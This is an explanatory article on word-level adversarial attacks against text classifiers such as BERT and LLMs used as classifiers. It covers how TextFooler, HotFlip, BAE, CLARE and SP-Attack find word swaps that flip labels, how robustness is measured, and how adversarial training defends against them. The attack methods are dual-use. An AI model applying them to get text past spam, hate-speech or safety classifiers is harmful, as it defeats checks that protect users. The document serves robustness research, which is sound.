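# Using Adversarial Attacks to Build Text Classifiers That Withstand Altered Wording

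## How a word-level attack on a text classifier works

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. MIT News gave spam filtering and flagging hate speech as typical uses in *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you*. A small change in wording can make the model choose the wrong label even when a reader sees no important difference. Word-level attacks are programs that search for such changes by replacing, inserting or deleting whole words. Researchers use the results to find a classifier's weaknesses and to build classifiers that are harder to fool.

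### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a classifier must first turn words into numbers. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving classifiers robust, describes the usual design. The model looks up a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, for each word of the input. (Many models split rarer words into parts and look up each part.) The network combines the embeddings and outputs a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the prediction.

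A sentiment classifier that labels text positive or negative might give the invented film review "The film is a warm and funny surprise" a 0.96 probability of being positive. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" changes the list of numbers that enters the network, but probably only slightly, because training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. Even so, the network won't necessarily give the same answer for both versions.

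Large language models can also act as classifiers. The user supplies an instruction and the text, the model answers in ordinary words, and a program maps the answer to a label (*From Insight to Exploit*, 2025). Rewording works against these systems too. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 as classifiers and found them highly vulnerable when they had no training for the specific task.

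An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

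An attack is valid only if the altered text keeps its original correct label. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review will usually flip the prediction, as it should, because the correct label has changed too. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender, where replacing "she" with "he" changes the right answer and makes the attack invalid. Programs can check this condition only roughly, and the next section covers how often published attacks satisfy it.

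Attacks can also change single characters or whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026) treats word-level attacks as the main practical threat, on the grounds that spell-checkers catch many character changes and that rewritten sentences succeed less often and change the meaning more.

### The four components of an attack

Morris and colleagues' TextAttack is a software library that rebuilds published attacks from interchangeable parts. At its release it held 16 of them, each made up of four components:

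- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded. Usually any wrong label will do; a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label.
- a transformation, which proposes changes, for example swapping a word for one of its neighbours in a thesaurus.
- a set of constraints, which throw out unsuitable proposals. A constraint may require the same part of speech, a minimum similarity to the original sentence, or a limit on the share of words changed.
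- a search method, which decides what to try on the classifier and in what order.

In attacks that swap words, the transformation and the constraints together determine the substitution set, which is the list of replacements allowed for each word.

An attack needs a search method because there are usually too many combinations of substitutes to test them all. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, then each position has T + 1 options, counting the original word. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered texts as (T + 1)^W − 1. For a 40-word text with 10 substitutes per word, that is 11^40 − 1, or about 4.5 × 10^41. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 10^25 years. All practical attacks therefore test only some of the altered texts, so a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example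 exists.

The shortcuts an attacker can use depend on what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and read the model's outputs, which may include the probability of each label or only the label itself.

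### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the classifier's output probabilities. It is still a standard test. *destroR* (2025), which attacks Bangla text classifiers, lists it as one of the two standard baselines for black-box word substitution. The example below applies TextFooler to the film review, with invented scores.

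The program first ranks the words. It deletes each word in turn, submits what is left, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. (If a deletion flips the label by itself, the formula also adds the gain in the new label's probability.) It then drops "the", "is", "a" and "and", since swapping such function words tends to wreck the grammar. Four words remain:

| Deleted word | Probability of positive (0.96 before) | Importance |
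|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| warm | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| surprise | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The program starts with "funny". Using embeddings tuned so that synonyms lie close together, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction; 1 means exactly the same direction.) Suppose this gives "amusing", "hilarious", "comical", "joke" and "odd". The part-of-speech filter removes "joke" because it is a noun. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers, and the program discards any candidate whose sentence falls below a set similarity to the original. Suppose this removes "odd".

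The program submits the sentence with each of the three remaining candidates. "Hilarious" gives a positive probability of 0.97, "amusing" 0.90 and "comical" 0.67. None flips the label, so the program keeps "comical", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "warm". Two candidates pass the filters: "tender" lowers the probability to 0.59, and "cordial" to 0.41. With only two labels, anything below 0.5 means negative, so the attack stops and returns "The film is a cordial and comical surprise". If both words had flipped the label, the program would have picked the one that left the sentence closer to the original.

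The attack needed 14 queries: one for the original, eight for deletions and five for substitutions. Trying every combination of ten substitutes for each of the four content words would have meant testing 14,640 altered sentences. But TextFooler never revisits its earlier choices, so it might miss a pair of replacements that flips the label together if neither looks promising alone.

### Measuring success

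Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack on those 900 reviews then finds adversarial examples for 630 of them. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example, here 630/900, or 70%. The classifier still labels the other 270 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 270/1,000, or 27%. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, which here is 0.9 × 0.3.

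The fourth measure is the query budget, the number of times the attack can query the classifier for one text. If the 630 successes came with a budget of 200, a budget of 2,000 might bring 720, raising the success rate to 80% and cutting accuracy under attack to 18%. Budgets differ widely in practice. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows its attack 200 queries per text when producing training examples (covered in a later section) and 2,000 when testing the finished model. Liang and colleagues limit attacks to 100 queries per text.

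Papers also use different denominators for attack success rate. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines the rate as a share of all test texts, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. By that definition, the 630 successes give a rate of 63%.

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier on IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 215 words in their test. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of about 85% for the attack. On average, the attack changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review. On another set of film reviews, about 20 words each, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack used fewer queries on these reviews, 166 each, but changed 16.7% of the words.

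Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues instead picked words at random in the short reviews and changed the same share of words, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Deleting each word in turn takes one query per word, so long texts require many queries. An attacker who has the model can get similar information much faster. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for this, mainly for swapping characters, and then adapted it to words.

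It works with the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Let x be a word in the text and w a possible replacement, with embeddings e(x) and e(w). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position: it gives, for each number in the embedding, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The estimated effect of the swap is then

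change in loss ≈ g · (e(w) − e(x)),

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

HotFlip's formula looks slightly different because it represents a word as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that word's place and 0 everywhere else. *OutFlip* (2021) writes out this formula for words. Swapping x for w subtracts 1 at x's place and adds 1 at w's place, so the estimate is the derivative of the loss with respect to w's entry minus the derivative with respect to x's entry. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings, so by the chain rule the two derivatives are g · e(w) and g · e(x). Their difference is the expression above.

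As an example with two-number embeddings, let "funny" be (0.2, 0.9), "amusing" (0.3, 0.8) and "comical" (0.5, 0.4), and let g be (0.8, −0.5). The difference between "amusing" and "funny" is (0.1, −0.1), so the estimated rise in loss is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. For "comical" the difference is (0.3, −0.5) and the estimated rise is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, so "comical" is the better replacement by this estimate. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give g for every position at once, and scoring the whole vocabulary then takes only multiplication. To change several words, HotFlip uses beam search. At each step it makes one more change to each altered text it has kept, then keeps a handful of the best results.

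The formula is a first-order approximation. It treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate for tiny steps, but swapping one word for another is a larger step. A comparison by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, suggests how much this can weaken an attack. When they chose synonyms for words in film reviews with an estimate of this kind, applied to the model's output instead of its loss, one classifier's accuracy fell from 86.55% to 37.43%. When they tried each synonym on the classifier itself, going through the words in reading order, it fell to 10.00%.

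HotFlip's results on words were modest partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the swaps. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They also barred replacing function words or swapping a word for another form of itself. With these rules, they found 41 adversarial examples using one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, changing "good" to "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review fooled the classifier.

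Gradients have proved more useful for deciding which words to attack first. An attack can rank words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding instead of by deletion score, then test replacements on the classifier as TextFooler does. Yoo and colleagues tried both rankings against a BERT classifier of Yelp restaurant reviews. Deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts with an average of 189 queries, while gradient ranking succeeded on 33.2% with an average of 55. In a timing comparison in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, switching from deletion to gradient ranking cut TextFooler's running time from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

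### Other sources of replacements

TextFooler finds its synonyms among embeddings. Four other well-known attacks look elsewhere, and they also search differently.

PWWS, an attack by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It replaces names with others of the same type, such as one place for another. It ranks words by combining how much the prediction depends on each word with how much damage the word's best synonym does, so an influential word with no damaging synonym ranks lower. On film reviews, PWWS fooled a classifier by replacing 3.81% of the words, compared with 14.38% when it ranked words by influence alone.

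Zang and colleagues choose replacement words using HowNet, a database that describes the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word may replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes. The attack is usually called PSO, after its search method, particle swarm optimization. The search begins with 60 copies of the text, each with one random replacement. In each round, a copy may take words from its own best version so far and from the best version in the group, and it may receive another random replacement. The search stops when the classifier mislabels a copy, or after 20 rounds.

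BAE and CLARE use masked language models, which fill a blank in a sentence based on the words on both sides. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word, or inserts a blank next to it, and uses BERT to propose fillers, which tend to fit the sentence. For "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast with gradient-guided swaps, which tend to yield nonsense. However, a filler can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. "Bad" fits into "the food was good" as well as any synonym does, so BAE needs a sentence-similarity filter to remove such proposals.

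CLARE, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), adds a third operation that merges two neighbouring words into one, so that "funny surprise" might become "surprise". On a set of news articles, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts and changed 6.1% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% and changed 23.3%.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Search |
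|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | One word at a time, ordered by the word's influence combined with the damage its best synonym does |
| PSO | HowNet words that share a sense | A population of 60 altered texts, for up to 20 rounds |
| BAE | BERT fills a blank; replaces or inserts | One word at a time, ordered by deletion score |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fills a blank; replaces, inserts or merges | Finds the best operation at each position, then applies the most damaging first |

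All four use the classifier's probabilities. If the attacker sees only labels, deletion scores are of little use, because removing one word seldom changes the label. Liang and colleagues instead blank out words at random and look for a small group of words that keeps the label the same whenever the whole group is left in. The attack then replaces these words. In one short review, they were "great" and "character".

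Attacks differ in both their search method and their rules about which words may replace which, so comparing them by success rate alone can mislead. Yoo and colleagues separated these two factors by running many search methods over the same substitution sets. Against the BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with replacements from embeddings, TextFooler's deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts using 189 queries per text, and particle swarm succeeded on 47.2% using 20,279. With replacements from HowNet, the same deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9%. The choice of allowed substitutions affected success far more here than the choice of search method.

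The same caution applies to the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), which, like particle swarm, evolves a population of altered texts. In its best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, and it imposes no part-of-speech or similarity constraint on its replacements.

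## What attacks reveal about a classifier's weak points

The texts an attack alters show where a classifier is weak, because anyone can check which words were changed and whether the same words keep turning up. *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues at MIT, 2025) reports this check on the output of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE. The attacks targeted BERT classifiers of film reviews and of AG News, a collection of articles on world news, sports, business, and science and technology.

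Many successful attacks changed only one word, from 17% of TextFooler's successful attacks on news to 67% of BAE's on film reviews. Many of these attacks used the same word in different places. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news. An attacker who knows such a word needs to do little searching to find a change that fools the classifier.

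In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an MIT article about the work, Chandler (2025) quotes the senior author, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, as saying that "most of the time" the change was a single word. The paper's figures support this for BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but on news the share of single-word changes was no higher than 39% for any attack. Chandler also explains why this matters to companies. A bank, for example, may want a classifier to check each chatbot reply before the customer sees it and block any that amount to financial advice.

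### Kappa and rho

Xu and colleagues measure a word's power to change a classifier's labels. They take each training sentence that the classifier labels correctly and replace one word at a time with the word w, trying every position. If any of these versions gets a wrong label, w can flip that sentence. Kappa(w) is the share of correctly classified training sentences that w can flip.

Testing "never" on the film review means replacing each of its eight words in turn, from "Never film is a warm and funny surprise" to "The film is a warm and funny never". Kappa does not depend on grammar or meaning.

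Rho describes the whole classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a correctly classified sentence and a vocabulary word in which the word can't change the sentence's predicted class, no matter where it is placed.

The two measures are closely related. Let there be N sentences and V words, and let A(i, j) be 1 if word j can flip sentence i and 0 if it can't. Then

κ(word j) = (1/N) × the sum of A(i, j) over all sentences i

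ρ = (1/NV) × the sum of (1 − A(i, j)) over all sentences i and words j.

The ones in the second sum add up to NV, which gives 1 after the division. What remains to subtract is the sum of A(i, j) divided by NV, and that is the average of the kappas. So

ρ = 1 − the mean of κ over the vocabulary.

Here is an invented case with four sentences and three words:

| | "never" | "dull" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
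| Sentence 1 | flips | flips | no flip |
| Sentence 2 | flips | no flip | no flip |
| Sentence 3 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| Sentence 4 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| κ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean of the kappas is 0.25, so rho is 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same result, since 9 of the 12 don't flip.

Rho can improve when the attack success rate doesn't, because the success rate counts each sentence once, however many words can flip it. In the example, an attack with these three words succeeds on two sentences out of four, or 50%. If retraining stops "dull" from flipping sentence 1, the success rate stays at 50%, because "never" still flips that sentence, but rho rises to 10/12, or 0.83.

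### Estimating the two measures

Exact values take a lot of computing. News articles in the test averaged 43 words, and the vocabulary held about 20,000 words after Xu and colleagues left out punctuation and word fragments, so an average article had about 860,000 altered versions. One Nvidia V100 graphics processor needed 720 seconds per article, and the full measurement took 197 GPU hours. The film reviews were shorter, averaging 32 words, and took 115 GPU hours.

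Xu and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that looks for the likeliest flips first. For each sentence, it works as follows:

1. Blank out each position in turn and run the classifier on the result. Record the probability of the correct label and the gradient at the blank.
2. Use the gradient to estimate what would happen if each word in the vocabulary filled the blank.
3. Rank all the substitutions, from the lowest estimated probability of the correct label to the highest, and test them on the classifier in that order. Stop after m failures in a row.
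4. Try the words that have already flipped the most other sentences with the same label, each in its most promising position. Stop again after m failures in a row.

The estimate in the second step is the same kind of first-order approximation that HotFlip uses, except that it starts from a blank instead of the original word:

log p(correct label with w) ≈ log p(correct label with blank) + g · (e(w) − e(blank)).

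Suppose the review has a 0.60 probability of being positive when "funny" is blank. The natural logarithm of 0.60 is −0.51. If the inner product for "dull" is −0.90, the total is −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.24. "Dull" would therefore rank near the top.

When no single-word substitution can change the label of a 43-word article, the algorithm computes 43 gradients and, with m set to 512, runs 1,024 tests instead of 860,000.

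The algorithm checks each flip on the classifier before counting it, so it can miss flips but can't count false ones. Its kappas are therefore lower bounds, and its rho is an upper bound. With m set to 512, it estimated rho at 91.5% for news and 86.4% for film reviews, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%.

### What the measurements showed

Since rho is one minus the mean kappa, the exact values imply that an average word can flip 9.1% of the news articles and 16.2% of the film reviews. This power is spread widely. On news, 95% of words could flip at least 6.5% of the articles, and on film reviews 95% could flip at least 12.4%. For the top 0.1% of words, about 20 of them, the paper gives 38.7% and 49.4%. (Chandler writes that these words account for almost half of all the flips, but the figure is a share of sentences.)

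The high minimum is probably due more to the sentences than to the new words. Each substitution also removes a word, and a classifier that relies on "funny" may change its answer when that word is removed, whatever replaces it. If almost any word in the vocabulary can flip a sentence's label, that label was probably fragile before the attack.

The words with the highest kappa are more informative. On news, seven of the top ten had to do with technology, and "Linux" alone could flip the classification of 49% of the articles. Xu and colleagues deleted each of these words from 1,000 training articles that contained it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the classifier didn't need the word to recognise the topic. When they inserted the word into 1,000 articles that lacked it, accuracy fell steeply. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned a superficial correlation, since a sports report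 that mentions Linux once is still a sports report.

On film reviews, most of the top ten were negative words such as "never". Deleting them lowered accuracy more here, though it stayed above 70% for eight of the ten.

### SP-Attack

SP-Attack uses these measurements to attack a classifier. It places each of the 50 words with the highest estimated kappa in every position of the target text, which gives 50 × 32 = 1,600 candidates for a typical film review. It tests candidates in random order until it has found 50 that flip the label or has run out. It then picks the one with the highest score, which rises with similarity to the original and falls with awkward wording. The attack counts as a success only if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the original and altered sentences a cosine similarity above 0.8.

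These are the success rates against BERT, in percent, with the share of texts on which the attack succeeded by changing a single word:

| Attack | News, any number of words | News, one word | Film reviews, any number of words | Film reviews, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 11.1 | 72.4 | 35.6 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 6.9 | 41.3 | 27.5 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 32.6 | 90.0 | 59.6 |
| SP-Attack | 82.7 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

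Xu and colleagues also tried SP-Attack on two more datasets and a smaller model, DistilBERT. It succeeded on at least 73% of texts in all eight combinations of dataset and model. In four of them, it beat every attack that could change several words.

Once prepared, SP-Attack used 470 queries per film review, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. But the preparation includes estimating the kappas, which took 12,242 queries for each sentence used. With 1,000 sentences, an attacker would have to attack about 12,000 texts before SP-Attack used fewer queries in total than CLARE. The preparation also needs gradients, so an outsider who sees only the classifier's output can't do it. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list of words and leak it.

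### Which flips are errors

Kappa includes flips where the new label is correct, as when "bad" replaces "good". This matters more for film reviews, where the most powerful words were mostly negative, than for news, where one word rarely decides the topic. Part of the gap between the two rhos may therefore come from differences between the tasks.

A higher rho isn't always better. A classifier with a rho of 1 would keep the same label after any single-word change to a sentence it had labelled correctly. If it labelled "The film is good" positive, it would also label "The film is bad" positive. A program that labelled every text positive would also score 1, since its label could never change. Rho is useful for comparing classifiers with similar clean accuracy, but nobody knows its ideal value for a given task.

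*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. Training can target both faults, as the next section explains.

SP-Attack filters its results for similarity, so its successes should include fewer correct flips than kappa does. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the attacked sentences still belonged to their original label:

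| Attack | News: label kept | Film reviews: label kept |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| SP-Attack | 87% | 93% |

Multiplying success rates by these shares gives a rough estimate of how often each attack exposes a real error. For film reviews, the estimate is about 87% for SP-Attack and 50% for TextFooler. The true figures may be lower. The workers rated only texts on which all three attacks had succeeded, 100 from each dataset, and such texts may need gentler changes than most. The workers were also shown the label and asked whether they agreed with it, which may have encouraged them to agree.

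### Do attacked texts keep their meaning?

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they said that it preserved meaning, grammar and the label a human would choose. Later studies disputed this.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people to rate their agreement that an attack's changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an attack that evolves a population of texts averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier labeled the new version negative, which seems reasonable.

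Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews, and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. Most of the drop came from the rule on word similarity. Removing that rule raised the success rate on the short reviews back to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check changed it by only a point.

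A few clear errors remained under the stricter rules. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when the attack changed "film" to "films".

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers short passages with one word changed and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Workers gave an average rating above "somewhat agree" to 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's and 3% of BAE's. BAE did worst even though it sets a strict minimum for sentence similarity, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, which suggests that the encoder is a poor measure of meaning.

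Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution passed. They estimated the valid share as

the sum of p(i) × q^i over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable substitutions. With q at 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has a 5.8% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Overall, about 4% of TextFooler's successes passed, and about 1% of BAE's. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which they aren't, but Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too generous to the attacks.

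TextFooler compared each altered text with the previous altered version, so the text could drift away from the original in small steps. Comparing each altered text with the original instead, at the same threshold, reduced the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

Much of the disagreement arises because a text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label. In the previous section, TextFooler changed "warm and funny" to "cordial and comical". A careful rater could say that the meaning had changed, but the review is still positive, so the classifier is wrong to call it negative. Hauser and colleagues would reject this example, but it meets the definition of an adversarial example used here.

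Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured both. They showed 378 people more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by nine attacks. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The attacks differed greatly:

| Texts | Correct label from people |
|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
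| PWWS | 74.8% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

TextFooler's figure didn't differ significantly from the originals', although people gave it only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. BAE and CLARE scored little better than guessing between the two labels would. The CLARE result conflicts with the 83% Xu and colleagues found on film reviews. The two studies chose their texts differently and asked different questions, which suggests that no single rating study should settle the matter.

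How much grammar and style matter depends on who reads the text. People in the study suspected a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the originals. Such suspicion could ruin a phishing email, but Morris and colleagues point out that someone downloading a pirated document may not care about odd wording.

### Why the substitutes are often wrong

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that the PWWS attack often replaces a word with a synonym for the wrong sense. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", the right synonym for "recommend" is "commend", but PWWS may use "urge", which belongs to another sense. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 PWWS substitutions in news articles and found that 20.2% matched the sense in the text, while 75.4% belonged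 to a different sense.

Other sources did worse by this standard. The 30 nearest words in the kind of embeddings TextFooler uses included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT's 30 best fillers for a blank included an average of 0.08. But the test counts only synonyms listed in WordNet, so it rejects any suitable replacement that WordNet omits. It also relies on a program that sometimes misidentifies a word's sense.

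Some researchers have responded by improving the attacks. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) found that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be thrown out because their meaning had changed. The researchers trained a new sentence encoder to filter candidates, and the rate of genuine successes was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high as with existing encoders. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses language models to produce the substitutions, and both human raters and GPT-4 preferred its examples to those from earlier attacks. *LBA* (2026) has GPT-4o check whether an attack succeeded only by changing the meaning.

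Recent attacks can still change the meaning of the text they alter. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of the attack's rated samples kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all the samples came from attacks on a classifier already trained to resist them, which may have pushed the search towards more drastic changes.

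The high success rates of the older attacks therefore overstate how often classifiers make real errors. The low success rates under strict rules may understate it, since those rules also reject altered texts whose correct label hasn't changed.

### From weak points to design

Besides recurring words like "Linux", attacks point to three other weaknesses.

*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) attributes classifiers' vulnerability to the very different representations they give similar texts. In the estimate from the previous section, the inner product g · (e(w) − e(x)) can't exceed the length of g times the distance between the two embeddings, so moving synonyms closer together lowers the limit on how much a swap can raise the estimated loss. In the earlier numerical example, "amusing" was 0.14 from "funny", so swapping them could raise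 the estimated loss by at most 0.13. "Comical" was 0.58 away, which allowed a rise of up to 0.55.

Attacks also tend to use rare words. PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into one that was "impertinent" and "odoriferous", which changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the training data. For PWWS on IMDB, the average logarithm of the count fell from 6.9 for the original words to 4.4 for the replacements, or from about 1,000 occurrences to about 80. Hauser and colleagues found a similar pattern for TextFooler on AG News, where the median fell from 736 occurrences to 18.

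Rarity alone doesn't explain why attacks work, though. When Mozes and colleagues swapped random words for random synonyms, the replacements were even rarer than those used in attacks, yet accuracy on IMDB fell only from 93.4% to 87.3%, compared with 41.0% under the PWWS attack. Attacks introduce rarer words partly because most synonyms of a common word are less common. People who write adversarial examples by hand rely on rare words much less than programs do, according to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), so a defence based on rarity may miss their attacks.

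The last weakness is how a model splits text into units. Morris and colleagues note that changing one character can turn a familiar word into one the model doesn't recognise, while a reader easily sees what was meant. A model has a learned embedding for "funny" but might have to piece "fumny" together from fragments.

Each finding suggests a change to the classifier or its input. If the embeddings of synonyms are scattered, training can pull them together, or a program can give all the synonyms one shared code, as in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019).

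| Finding | Design response |
|---|---|
| The same few words flip many labels | Add correctly labelled sentences containing such words to the training data, as Xu and colleagues do with SP-Defense |
| Synonyms have distant embeddings | Pull synonyms together during training (Yang and colleagues), or give them one shared code (*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*) |
| Substitutes are often rare words | Replace rare words with common synonyms and see whether the prediction changes (Mozes and colleagues) |
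| Small spelling changes produce unfamiliar units | Correct the spelling before the model splits the text |

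## Training on attacked sentences

Adversarial training uses an attack to generate training data. The attack alters some of the training texts to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier trains on the altered texts alongside the originals. Each altered text keeps the label of its original, so the method depends on the attack not changing which label is correct.

### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training texts. Adversarial training adds a second loss. For a text x with the correct label y, the sum to minimise is

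L(x, y) + α · L(A(x), y),

where L is the loss, A(x) is the altered text that the attack produces from x, and α sets how much the altered text counts. Training minimises the average of this sum over the training texts.

In the film review example from the first section, the classifier gave "The film is a warm and funny surprise" a 0.96 probability of being positive. It gave TextFooler's version, "The film is a cordial and comical surprise", a probability of 0.41. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, it is 0.04 for the original and 0.89 for the altered version. With α set to 1, the sum is 0.93, and nearly all of it comes from the altered version. Training will therefore mostly push the model to rate "cordial and comical" as more positive.

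The best attack on a text depends on the model. Once the model has learned to handle "cordial and comical", some other pair of synonyms may fool it. A defender therefore has to decide how often to rerun the attack.

### Attacking once or repeatedly

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, distinguish offline from online augmentation. In offline augmentation, a program attacks a finished model once, adds the altered sentences to the training data and trains a new model on the combined data. In online augmentation, the program keeps attacking the current model during training, so the examples change as the model does.

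Early experiments generated their adversarial examples before training began, and they achieved little. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built an attack that evolves a population of altered texts. It succeeded on 97% of the IMDB film reviews they tested. They then generated 1,000 adversarial examples from the training reviews, added them to the training set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model labelled almost all of the added examples correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set. They saw this as a sign of how varied their attack's output was. The small number of examples may also have mattered, since IMDB has 25,000 training reviews.

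TextFooler's creators had slightly more success when they retrained BERT with examples that had fooled it. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. On SNLI, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. (SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.)

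In *LexicalAT*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained the attacker, a generator that replaces words using WordNet, to fool the classifier while the classifier learned to resist. This reduced test errors for several kinds of network, including BERT. But the generator could also swap a word for a related one, such as "fox" for "wolf", which would change the correct label in some tasks.

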